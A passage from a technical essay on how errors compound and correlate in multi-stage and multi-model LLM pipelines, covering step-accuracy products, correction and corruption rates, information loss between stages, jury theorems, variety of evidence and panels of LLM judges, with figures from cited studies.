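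A scorer can also see an earlier response without assuming that it was right. If it gives step 3 low confidence because it suspects a mistake in step 1, multiplying the scores for the two steps counts that doubt twice.

### Do step accuracies predict the end result?

In tests with AI agents, the product of step accuracies has mostly been lower than the observed success rate, but dependence between steps is not the only possible reason. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks that involved calling simulated web services, and also on the subtasks separately. For chains of two, the product of the separate success rates and the observed success rate were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41%, but the observed rate was 74%. These figures leave out two of the 11 simulated environments with full-length chains, because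 no model passed their 20-task chains.

Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model and environment, so differences in average ability between models do not explain the gap. They suggest two other causes. A model that handles the early subtasks in an environment tends to handle the later ones too, and the grader checked only the last subtask and any earlier ones it depended on. This grading rule could explain the result by itself. If only about seven of the 20 subtasks had to be right, independent failures at the same average rate would give a success rate of 74%.

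Lin and colleagues measured the dependence more directly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks where they could label every step right or wrong. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to be right if all the earlier ones had been, and multiplying the steps' probabilities gave too low a result beyond the first few steps. They found much weaker evidence in chains of questions, where only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and that correlation was barely distinguishable from zero.

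Steps that look essential may also be unnecessary. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested coding agents on scientific imaging problems and compared their final results with the correctness of their plans and code modules. The table shows how many tasks succeeded in each group. The figure for a wrong plan with correct modules follows from the published totals.

| | Modules correct | Modules wrong |
|---|---|---|
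| Plan correct | 5 of 7 | 8 of 22 |
| Plan wrong | 1 of 6 | 3 of 22 |

Both stages were correct in only 7 of the 57 tasks, but 17 tasks succeeded. In 12 of those 17, the agent succeeded despite a faulty plan or modules, often because error messages or poor images led it to fix the problem. Two tasks failed even though both stages were correct. The probability that both stages are correct would therefore be a poor estimate of success, even if the pipeline calculated it perfectly.

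Multiplication makes even less sense when each stage can replace the previous answer. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) found that GPT-4o alone correctly answered 44% of exam questions from AGIEval. When three GPT-4o stages worked in turn, each seeing the current answer, accuracy rose to 57%. Multiplying three accuracies of 44% would give less than 9%.

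For pipelines of this kind, Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, proposes measuring two rates for each stage: how often it corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Then:

accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − corruption rate) + error rate before × correction rate

In one test, the model Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems. It then answered them again after seeing solutions by another model, Mistral. It corrected 39.5% of its wrong answers but changed 27.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 67.4% (0.838 × 0.728 + 0.162 × 0.395).

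Applying the equation stage by stage predicts the accuracy of a longer pipeline, as long as each stage's chance of producing a right answer depends only on whether the answer it receives is right. Reitich tested this on a pipeline in which Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 for checking and correction. Reitich estimated the rates from two sets of problems and tested the prediction on a third.

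With one set of rates for all problems, the predicted accuracy was 12 points too high for pairs of equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic. It was 4 to 7 points too low for the other four groups. As in the mixture of easy and hard cases, the average hides the cases that go badly. Using separate rates for each group reduced the error in all six groups, to 2 points for the equations and 6 points for the most complex arithmetic.

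A step's accuracy can also depend on the length of the task. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models on repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, using about 200,000 prompts. A constant, independent chance of error for each output token did not fit the results well. They proposed instead that small errors in how the model attends to its input build up with length, and the output goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. The simplest version, with two ways to go wrong, gives an accuracy of 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)) at length c, where r reflects the model's noise.

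Suppose this formula gives an accuracy of 90% at length 10. It then gives 44% at length 20, while treating the task as two independent halves gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The product is too high here because it uses an error rate from short tasks to predict long ones. Raju and Netrapalli argue that the small errors are correlated, since the model repeatedly applies the same slightly wrong parameters. However, a version of the formula that assumes uncorrelated errors fits about equally well, so the fit alone does not establish the correlation.

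### A million steps, a few of them much harder

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that is both serial and redundant. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate step, and copies of GPT-4.1 mini voted on it until one answer led by three votes.

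If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose each vote is wrong 0.1% of the time and the task has about a million steps. With one vote per step, a perfect run is practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

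This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. If votes on just one of the million steps were wrong 40% of the time, the average error rate would hardly change, but the chance of a perfect run would fall from 99.9% to 77%.

The pipeline completed all the moves without an error, but some steps were unusually difficult. If all steps had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were rare, so removing them had little effect on the average error rate. The main benefit of discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted was that fewer steps had two wrong votes.

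One step needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies, GPT-4.1 mini mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Another run with the same prompt could easily repeat that misreading.

The puzzle suits this approach unusually well. Each call received a reliable strategy and a complete description of the current position, so it needed nothing else from earlier steps. The moves are also very similar. The steps of a workflow that mixes planning, research and calculation would vary more, so its designer could not rely so heavily on an average error rate.

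### Information lost between stages

Many pipelines pass on much less information. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same mathematics pipelines. In one, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also received the original problem. The models, stages and instructions were the same in both. They call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the *decomposition tax*.

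The largest tax in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for a four-stage pipeline that used Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Four stages, later stages cannot see the problem | 15.0% |
| Four stages, every stage sees the problem | 55.5% |
| One call | 79.5% |

The tax was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. Longer prompts alone did not explain it. On GSM-Hard, three models were no more accurate when given a version of the problem with nearly every word blanked out.

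Suppose Ann has 12 apples, three more than Ben, and a pipeline must find how many they have together. The first stage follows its instructions by listing the numbers 12 and 3 and recording that the answer should be a total, but it leaves out the relationship between the numbers. The next stage adds them and gets 15 instead of 21. Every later stage lacks the same fact, so the omission is a shared cause of failure. If a designer had tested each stage with the full problem in view, the product of those accuracies would overestimate the actual pipeline's accuracy.

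The wording of a single instruction can change the tax substantially. In a three-stage pipeline with Gemma 3 12B, the tax was 36.5 points when the first stage had to list the quantities and the question. It fell to 7 points when the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them". The addition reduced the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500.

Showing the original problem to just one later stage can recover most of the lost accuracy, but only if that stage comes after the information was lost. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline whose second stage left out information. Showing the problem to the third stage raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 25 points gained from showing it to every stage. Showing it only to the second stage reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. All seven models did better on both sets of problems when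 the stage after the loss saw the problem than when the stage before it did.

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which stages would lose accuracy, based on the kind of information each stage received and whether its instructions let it reason afresh. On new pipelines, their rule failed three of the four tests that set it apart from a simpler rule, and the fourth was inconclusive. They therefore recommend measuring the loss one stage at a time, in the pipeline itself. This check is still necessary with newer models. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in a single call, but its tax in the four-stage pipeline was still 37 points.

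## How much does agreement between components confirm an answer?

Two components that agree are more likely to be right than one alone, unless they would have agreed just as readily on a wrong answer. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in response to evidence, gives the size of the increase. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the answer is right.

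### Two votes on a yes-or-no question

Suppose the correct answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and a component gets it right 80% of the time in either case. If the component answers yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds of yes rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. How much a second component's yes changes those odds depends on how the two components' errors are related.

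| Relation between errors | Both say yes when yes is right | Both say yes when no is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 6 | 86% |
| One copies the other | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

If errors are independent, a second matching vote multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4, just as the first vote did. At a correlation of 0.5, the second component repeats the first one's answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A copy of the first component always agrees with it, so its vote leaves the odds unchanged.

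If a claim was improbable to begin with, the same evidence can leave it more likely false than true. When only one claim in ten is true, two yes votes raise the probability to 64% if the errors are independent, but to 40% if their correlation is 0.5 and 31% if the second vote is a copy of the first. In the last two cases, a pipeline that assumed independence would accept a claim that is probably false.

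The calculation also needs separate error rates for true and false claims. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, two models accepted the same 30% of false claims on average. Even if two such models accepted every true claim, their joint acceptance of a claim would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.3, or 3.3. With even prior odds, a claim they both accepted would then have a 77% probability of being true.

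### When there are several ways to be wrong

If a question has several wrong answers, two components that both err may choose different ones, so a match is stronger evidence than on a yes-or-no question. Let m be the agreement when both are wrong. Then:

P(right, given agreement) = P(both right) / (P(both right) + m × P(both wrong))

The table applies this to two components that are each right 80% of the time.

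| Agreement when both are wrong | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (ten options, all wrong ones equally tempting) | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 33% (four options, all wrong ones equally tempting) | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| 100% (one wrong answer attracts every error) | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Agreement is strong evidence even at a correlation of 0.5 if the wrong answers are spread across many options, but if they all fall on one tempting option, it is only as informative as it would be on a yes-or-no question.

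These figures are averages over all the answers on which two components might agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when the shared answer is a common mistake. Suppose four options are equally likely to be right, and whenever option C is wrong, 80% of errors fall on it and 10% on each of the other two wrong options. When C is right, errors are spread evenly over the other three. Two components with independent errors that agree on C are right 89% of the time, while two that agree on any other option are right 99% of the time. A pipeline that only counts matching answers gives both kinds of agreement the same weight.

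### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that one voter's being right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises with each increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

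Voters, like language models, can share causes of error without influencing one another, so secret ballots do not make votes independent in the sense the jury theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat.

Some forms of dependence only slow the convergence that the theorem predicts. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe earlier models in which voters follow opinion leaders or, as in a 1992 paper by Ladha, a few dominant schools of thought. In those models, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1 as the jury grows, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated.

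The variance formula behind the effective number of votes helps explain this condition. If the average correlation r shrinks towards zero as the jury grows, the share of correct votes settles at the voters' accuracy p, which is above one half. If r stays fixed, the variance of that share never falls below p(1 − p)r, so the share keeps varying from question to question, however large the jury, and may stay below one half on some questions.

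### When every juror sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List's own model changes the limit of convergence as well as its speed. In Condorcet's theorem, each juror's vote is a separate signal about the truth. In a courtroom, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another and of whether the defendant is guilty.

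This breaks Condorcet's assumption. If we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit, the evidence must be misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would not help us predict the eleventh.

Dietrich and List define a competent juror as one who is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer does not know the truth and can be wrong if, say, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Let t be the probability that the ideal reading of the evidence is true, and M the probability that most jurors reach that reading. If t is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, then:

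P(majority right) = t × M + (1 − t) × (1 − M)

The second term covers cases where the jury misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the truth by accident. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the expression approaches t, because adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings but not for misleading evidence.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 87.5% of the time. A single juror is then right 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125). The table shows the probability of guilt after a unanimous guilty verdict, if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand.

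| Jurors, all voting guilty | Independent jurors, each right 80% of the time | Jurors with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 12 | Over 99.99% | 90% |

When jurors share the same evidence, a unanimous verdict from three of them brings the probability of guilt within a fraction of a percentage point of the highest level that a jury of any size could establish. That level is below 95%, so no jury could satisfy a court that required 95% to convict. In a very large jury, the margin doesn't matter. A unanimous verdict supports guilt no more than a majority of about 87.5% does, because both show only which side the evidence favors.

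Models in a pipeline can easily agree on a wrong answer because they share a source. Suppose three models check whether a firm spent enough to qualify for a tax credit, and all three read a retrieved document that gives last year's threshold. If they read it correctly, they will agree on the wrong answer. Their agreement confirms only what is in the document, and adding more models that read it wouldn't change that. To catch the error, the pipeline would need a second source for the threshold.

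### Can a larger panel do worse?

Theorists can make independence more plausible by holding more of the common causes fixed, but this makes Condorcet's other assumption, that voters always do better than a coin flip, less plausible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters may usually be right across all questions and yet usually be wrong on those where the evidence misleads.

A large panel's accuracy therefore depends on how many questions each voter is more likely to get wrong than right, and you can't determine that from the average correlation. Consider two sets of yes-or-no questions. In set A, each voter is right 100% of the time on half of the questions and 60% of the time on the rest. In set B, each voter is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Votes are independent on any given question. In both sets, a single voter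 is right 80% of the time and the error correlation is 0.25.

| Voters | Majority right, set A | Majority right, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

On set A, each voter is more likely than not to be right on every question, so a large enough panel gets every question right despite the correlation. On set B, a panel of five does better than a panel of 101, because a small panel sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck and a very large one almost never does. The same thing happens with repeated runs of one model.

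Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, sum up their alternative to Condorcet's theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They replace the assumption that voters are always competent with a weaker one, *tendency to competence*. Voters' probability of being right must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls below one half by the same margin. If voters are right 40% of the time on some questions, they must be right 60% of the time on at least as many others. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy then rises towards the share of questions on which voters do better than a coin flip, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as one.

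Set B violates this assumption because it has questions at 40% but none at 60%. Whether language models satisfy the assumption on a given task has to be tested. Average accuracy isn't enough to tell, since both sets have the same average.

The best panel size can also depend on correlations among three or more voters' errors. Kaniovski (2008) proves that, for one family of equally competent juries with positively correlated votes, adding jurors can reduce accuracy up to a certain size and improve it beyond that. Set B shows the reverse pattern.

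### Is a different witness always better than the same one twice?

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about two instruments or witnesses that give the same report. The *variety-of-evidence thesis* holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Agreement from a second model would then confirm an answer more strongly than agreement from a second run of the first. But Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that the thesis can fail.

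In this model, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, and an instrument reports whether that consequence holds. The instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report at random, with a fixed probability, whether or not the consequence holds. Reports from different instruments are independent conditional on whether the consequence holds.

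In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 50%. The consequence holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. A first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second raises it to 80% if it comes from the same instrument, but only to 77% if it comes from a different one.

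A second yes from the same instrument confirms the answer more than a yes from a different instrument would, because it is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. This outweighs the loss of independence. A source that gives a yes at random only a fifth of the time would rarely do so twice in a row. Two yeses from one instrument raise the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 76%, while one yes from each of two instruments raises that probability to only 46% for each.

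When two reports concern the same consequence, getting both from one source confirms more than getting them from two independent sources only if the chance that a source is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable source says no, exceeds one half. The product can't exceed one half if a source is at least as likely to be reliable as not, or if an unreliable source says yes at least half the time. The exception would therefore not cover models that tend to accept claims too readily.

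Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random. If a source is unreliable because of a systematic bias, it will give the same report again, so repeating the question reveals nothing. With the same numbers as before, assuming systematic bias instead of randomness reverses the result.

| Source of the second yes | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources are biased |
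|---|---|---|
| Same source | 80% | 65% |
| Different source | 77% | 77% |

Copies of a language model usually make the same mistakes, so most of these mistakes are better described as systematic bias than as random error. The exceptions are mistakes that vary from run to run.

The thesis still failed in some cases after Claveau's change. When two sources were partly independent, more independence sometimes gave weaker confirmation, though only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier then showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the thesis can fail even for sources that are probably reliable, if variety means testing different consequences of a hypothesis.

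To put one of their numerical examples in terms of fraud, suppose a firm has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and a model looks for two warning signs. Each sign appears in 33% of fraudulent firms and 1% of honest ones. The model has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable model has a 33% chance of always reporting a sign and a 67% chance of never reporting one. One positive report raises the probability of fraud to 79%. Asking about the same sign again doesn't change that, but if the model also reports the other sign, the probability falls to 67%.

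The fall occurs because even fraudulent firms seldom show both signs, so two positive reports are better explained by a model that always says yes. The probability that the model has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after one positive report and to 67% after two. When a pipeline asks one model to check several symptoms of the same problem, a full set of positive findings can be a reason to suspect the model.

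Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. Their result on a narrower question, which matters more for pipelines, has no exceptions. When two sources test the same consequence and unreliable sources are biased, agreement from the second source confirms more if its reliability is fully independent of the first's than if they share the same reliability.

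It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that both ways of modelling unreliability make an unreliable source's report completely irrelevant to the hypothesis, but a language model that is often wrong can still be informative. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) defines variety differently, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and finds that the thesis holds in many of its models.

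### Predicting shared errors from three numbers

The formulas so far use either a pair of components or a probability of misleading evidence that would be hard to measure. Liu's formulas for a whole panel instead use three quantities that a developer can estimate on questions with known answers:

- a, the models' average accuracy
- r, their average error correlation
- s, the probability that a model that errs chooses the most tempting wrong answer

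The model assumes that each question has its own probability of a correct answer, shared by every panel member. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean a and a spread that produces the correlation r. Given the question, panel members answer independently. Wrong answers other than the tempting one never match each other.

If j models have already missed a question, the probability that the next one misses it too is

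((1 − a)(1 − r) + jr) / ((1 − r) + jr)

This rearranges one factor in Liu's formula. If three models each have an accuracy of 0.8 and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the first model errs 20% of the time. When it errs, the second errs 52% of the time, and when both err, the third errs 66% of the time. All three therefore err on 0.20 × 0.52 × 0.66 = 6.8% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

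All three give the same wrong answer only if each also chooses the tempting one. If s is 0.6, this happens on 0.6³ × 6.8% = 1.5% of questions. Liu calls this rate the *shared-error floor*, because a system that looks only for disagreement cannot detect these errors.

| Three models, a = 0.8 and s = 0.6 | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 6.8% |
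| All three give the same wrong answer | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| An answer that exactly two models give is right | 91% | 73% |

The last two rows apply Bayes' rule to the panel's answers. Correlation makes a unanimous answer about seven times as likely to be wrong, but it is still right nearly 98% of the time. Correlation reduces the accuracy of a two-to-one answer much more. When errors are correlated, a split vote suggests that the question is hard, so the majority answer is less likely to be right than a single model's answer is on average.

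The shared-error floor falls as the panel grows, because a larger panel is less often unanimous about any answer. But the majority can still be wrong. In an infinitely large panel, the right answer wins only if more models choose it than choose the tempting one, which requires more than 37.5% of the models to be right when s is 0.6. With the values in the example, about 10% of questions fall short of that, so the panel's accuracy could not exceed about 90%. As in the jury theorems, the limit depends on how many questions mislead most voters.

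Liu's formula for the vote's accuracy is more optimistic than the formula for shared errors because it counts every tie as a win for the right answer. In the example, it gives three models an accuracy of 89%. But on almost 7% of questions, one model is right and the other two give different wrong answers. A real vote can't settle these ties, and choosing among the three answers at random would reduce the accuracy to 85%.

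Assuming a single tempting answer is another simplification. On MMLU-Pro, a calculation based on that assumption predicted that the panel would share a wrong answer on 41% of questions, but the observed rate was 14%. Liu therefore replaces s with a separate probability for each of several tempting answers, raises each probability to the power of the panel size and adds the results. If two answers each attracted 30% of errors, the floor in the example would fall from 1.5% to 0.4%.

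How a developer measures s also matters. Liu describes it as the share of wrong answers that fall in the largest group of matching ones. When only one model misses a question, its answer counts as the largest group even though no other answer matches it, so small panels of accurate models can make s look too high. Measuring s also requires reliable grading. Two of the six shared errors that Liu examined on GPQA were correct answers that the grader had failed to recognise.

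### Voting on each premise

A pipeline that divides a question into subquestions can check whether models agree on each subquestion or only on the final answer. For example, a firm might qualify for a tax credit only if it meets five conditions. Three models could vote on each condition, and the pipeline could combine the five results to decide whether the firm qualifies. Alternatively, each model could judge all five conditions itself and vote only on whether the firm qualifies.

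Philosophers call these the *premise-based* and *conclusion-based* procedures. In *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) used Condorcet's theorem to ask which is better at finding the truth.

Suppose each model is right about each condition 80% of the time, and errors are independent across models and conditions. A majority vote of three models is then right about a given condition 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. It is right about all five conditions 0.896⁵ = 58% of the time, compared with 0.8⁵ = 33% for a single model. The final decision can also be correct when some of those judgments are wrong.

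| Procedure | Right decision, firm meets all five conditions | Right decision, firm fails one condition |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 33% | 92% |
| Three models vote on the conclusion | 25% | 98% |
| Three models vote on each condition | 58% | 93% |

When the firm qualifies, voting on the conclusion is worse than using one model. Each model will probably make at least one mistake, and any mistake leads it to reject the firm, so a majority is even more likely to reject it. If the models vote on each condition instead, they can outvote individual mistakes before those affect the decision.

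When the firm fails one condition, voting on the conclusion does better, because a model that overlooks the failure will often make a second mistake and reject the firm anyway. This fits the general result in *Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004). The premise-based procedure is clearly superior if the goal is to reach the truth without any mistakes along the way. If only the final answer matters, it is usually better, but the conclusion-based procedure sometimes does better.

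The advantage of voting on premises disappears if the models are perfect copies. All three then make the same mistakes, so both procedures give the same result as one model, and the chance of getting all five conditions right stays at 33%.

A moderate correlation removes most of the gain as well. If the models' errors on each condition have a correlation of 0.4, and difficulty varies as in Liu's model, a majority of three is right about a condition only 82.5% of the time. The chance of getting all five conditions right is then 38%, compared with 33% for perfect copies and 58% for independent voters. All three figures assume that errors on different conditions are independent. They would be higher if the same firms were hard to judge on every condition, for the reason that applies to any serial steps, but the models would still tend to misjudge those firms together.

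## How much does a panel of models gain from its size?

A panel of models usually beats its average member but often fails to beat its best one, and most of the gain comes from the first few models. The gain depends on how close the models are in accuracy and whether their wrong answers coincide.

### Nine judges on ambiguous sentences

Kohli measured the gain for models that act as judges. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. People can reasonably disagree about such pairs, for instance about whether "The shop closed early on Friday" implies "The shop opened on Friday". In Kohli's data, 100 people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement among the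 people who labelled them.

On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges were right on 64% to 72% of items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. Most of that comes from the first few judges, since three are worth 1.69 votes on average and five are worth 1.96. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.56.

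To estimate how well independent judges would have performed, Kohli simulated a panel in which each judge kept its tendency to confuse particular labels but its votes did not depend on the others'. The table compares this simulation with the real panel on the three datasets and on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses.

| Task | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
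|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best judge on MNLI and did worse on the other three tasks. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made the vote slightly more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, would have raised the vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 73.3%.

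Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would be among independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and their label was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that unanimous independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the vote was right 63.1% of the time.

### How much depends on the human labels?

An "error" in this study is an answer that differs from the most common human label, which is not always a mistake. If 55 annotators say "neither" and 45 say "contradiction", nine judges that all answer "contradiction" share an error. All nine judges missed 51 of the MNLI items. Of these, 36 were in the most ambiguous third of the sample and only five in the least ambiguous third. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

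The choice of items therefore lowers the panel's accuracy and probably adds some correlation, but it doesn't explain most of the correlation. On RewardBench, where each item has a definite right answer, the average correlation was 0.44 and the nine votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel fell 6.8 percentage points short of the independent simulation there, instead of 22, because its judges made far fewer errors.

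Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three datasets, about twice as many as the panels of models. This comparison favours the people because the reference label is the majority view of the same annotators, so a reading that most of them share can never count as an error.

### Can weighted voting recover the loss?

Kohli tried three ways of weighting the judges. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without using the right answers. The second weights each judge by its measured accuracy. The third uses the error correlations to reduce the weight of judges that duplicate one another.

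| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

None of the weighting schemes helped consistently. Weights based on correlation closed a fifth of the gap between the panel and a simulation with independent votes on RewardBench, but made the vote worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the correlated votes are the problem and that no weighting scheme can fix it.

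That conclusion is too strong. If the weights are the judges' accuracies, they are too similar to matter. On MNLI, the five least accurate judges have a combined weight of 3.3 and the four most accurate have 2.8, so the weights cannot overturn a majority of five. They can change the outcome only when the vote is tied, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items. Relying entirely on the best judge is also a form of weighting, and on SNLI it would have closed 46% of the gap. But it requires knowing which judge is best, and that changed with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on RewardBench, but it was right on only 68% of the MNLI items, fewer than Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick.

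### A panel of 21 that beat its best judge

Scarinci and colleagues obtained a better result from a panel with nearly the same correlation. They used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to judge what product descriptions said about 12,726 products. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still right on 95.2% of the products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. The table gives the average accuracy of all panels of each kind.

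| Panel | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt each | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt each | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts each | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts each | 21 | 95.2% |

Three different models did better than one model with three prompts, and the first nine judges provided most of the gain. But extra prompts still added two points to a panel that already had seven models.

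The reference labels make the panel look more accurate than it was. A program had written each product description to fit an intended label. Whenever the panel's vote matched that label, which happened for 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without checking it, so the panel could not be marked wrong on those products. An expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong, all on products where the judges had been divided. Adjusted for how often the judges were divided, this error rate implies that the panel was wrong on a further 2.1% of all products, which reduces its accuracy to about 93%.

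The same correction could move the best judge's accuracy in either direction. The judge's true accuracy would be 90% if it had always sided with the majority on the mislabelled products, and 94% if it had always given the right label. Most judges did side with the majority on those products, so the panel probably kept some lead, but the data do not establish a lead of three points.

### Four models against twelve attempts by one

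Liu compared a panel of different models with repeated runs of a single model. Qwen3-235B attempted each problem 12 times. One method chose the most common answer among the 12 attempts. The other had three separately trained models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answer the problem once without seeing the attempts, and a program then chose the attempt that matched the most of their answers. Both methods chose from the same 12 attempts, so neither could succeed unless at least one was right.

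| Benchmark | Problems | Vote among the 12 attempts | Choice by the other models | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

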